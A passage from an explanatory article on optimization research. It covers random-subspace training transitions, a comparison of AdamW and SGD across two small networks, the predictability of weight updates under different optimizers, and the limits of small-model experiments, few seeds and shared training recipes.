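Geometry explains this transition. In three-dimensional space, a random line through a given point will almost certainly miss another line, but a random plane through that point will almost certainly meet it. Similarly, a random search space needs enough dimensions to meet the region of low loss. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this on simple quadratic functions by exact calculation, without an optimizer. In one case with 4,096 weights, where only 128 directions in weight space affected the loss, the transition came at about 115 dimensions. Because the transition also occurs in these functions, which are not neural networks, it passes the test for a universal constraint.

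They then compared AdamW with SGD on two networks, with 6,634 and 19,466 weights, using two kinds of random matrix. The table gives the number of dimensions at which half the runs succeeded.

| Network | Random matrix | AdamW | SGD | SGD / AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | Gaussian | 768 | 768 | 1.00 |
| Small fully connected network | Hadamard | 1,195 | 1,195 | 1.00 |
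| Small convolutional network | Gaussian | 6,144 | 9,728 | 1.58 |
| Small convolutional network | Hadamard | 3,072 | 6,144 | 2.00 |

Both optimizers produced a sharp transition in both networks. The position of the transition depended on the optimizer in the convolutional network, but no difference showed up in the other network. The average ratio, about 1.4, would describe neither network. A regression like Gowda and Mittal's, which gives each optimizer a single effect across all architectures, would miss this difference between the networks.

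The numbers are approximate because Cheng and colleagues tested only certain values of d. They searched a wider range of learning rates for SGD, but near the 9,728 result the best rate was at the edge of that range, so the true figure may be lower. The definition of success matters about as much as the optimizer. They counted a run as successful if its loss came within 0.05 of the loss of a network trained in the ordinary way. Changing this tolerance from 0.01 to 0.20 moved AdamW's transition by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6.

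Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, similarly found a shared pattern, though its level differed between settings. They tested how well a network's latest weight changes predict its next ones. One measure is the share of weights whose latest change has the same sign as their total change over the next five epochs (passes through the data). This share would be about half if the signs were random.

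At equal training loss on a vision transformer, agreement was highest with SAM, an optimizer designed to find flat regions of the loss surface, and stayed near one half with Muon. Agreement was lower with Adam than with SGD over most of the range they shared. But under nearly all the training setups, biases and normalization weights moved more predictably than the large weight matrices (29 of 32 comparisons).

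Comparing the optimizers at equal loss rules out the simplest explanation, that some had made more progress in training. But optimizers that reach the same loss can still differ in other ways, such as momentum and step size. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating predictability as a mark of quality, because some optimizers that performed well had high scores and others had low ones.

### Small models and shared recipes

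Most of these experiments used small networks because testing every combination of several factors takes hundreds or thousands of runs. It is hard to know how far the results extend to larger networks. The effect of removing the softmax appeared in models with a billion weights, but the tests of forgetting and the transition between AdamW and SGD used networks millions of times smaller than the largest language models.

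Small numbers of seeds cause a separate problem. If a fraction q of runs behaves unusually, the chance that n independent runs include none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If an outcome occurs in 20% of runs, three runs would miss it about half the time, and ten runs would miss it about 11% of the time. Researchers would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Three similar runs are therefore reasonable evidence of the usual outcome, but they are poor evidence that it is the only one.

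Studying many published models would not reliably separate the effects of the optimizer and the architecture, because companies tend to use similar recipes. If every model in a sample uses softmax attention, a regression cannot estimate the effect of softmax, which becomes part of the constant β₀. If every transformer uses Adam and every convolutional network uses SGD, the data can show only the combined effect of architecture and optimizer. Attention sinks and outlier activations could then look like properties of language models in general, although both shrink greatly when researchers change one part of the recipe.

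Some combinations of optimizer and architecture are rare because they work badly. Transformers are difficult to train quickly with SGD, so *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* compares SGD with Adam on a simpler network. The rare combinations are therefore often the hardest to test, and a result from a simpler network may not apply to transformers.
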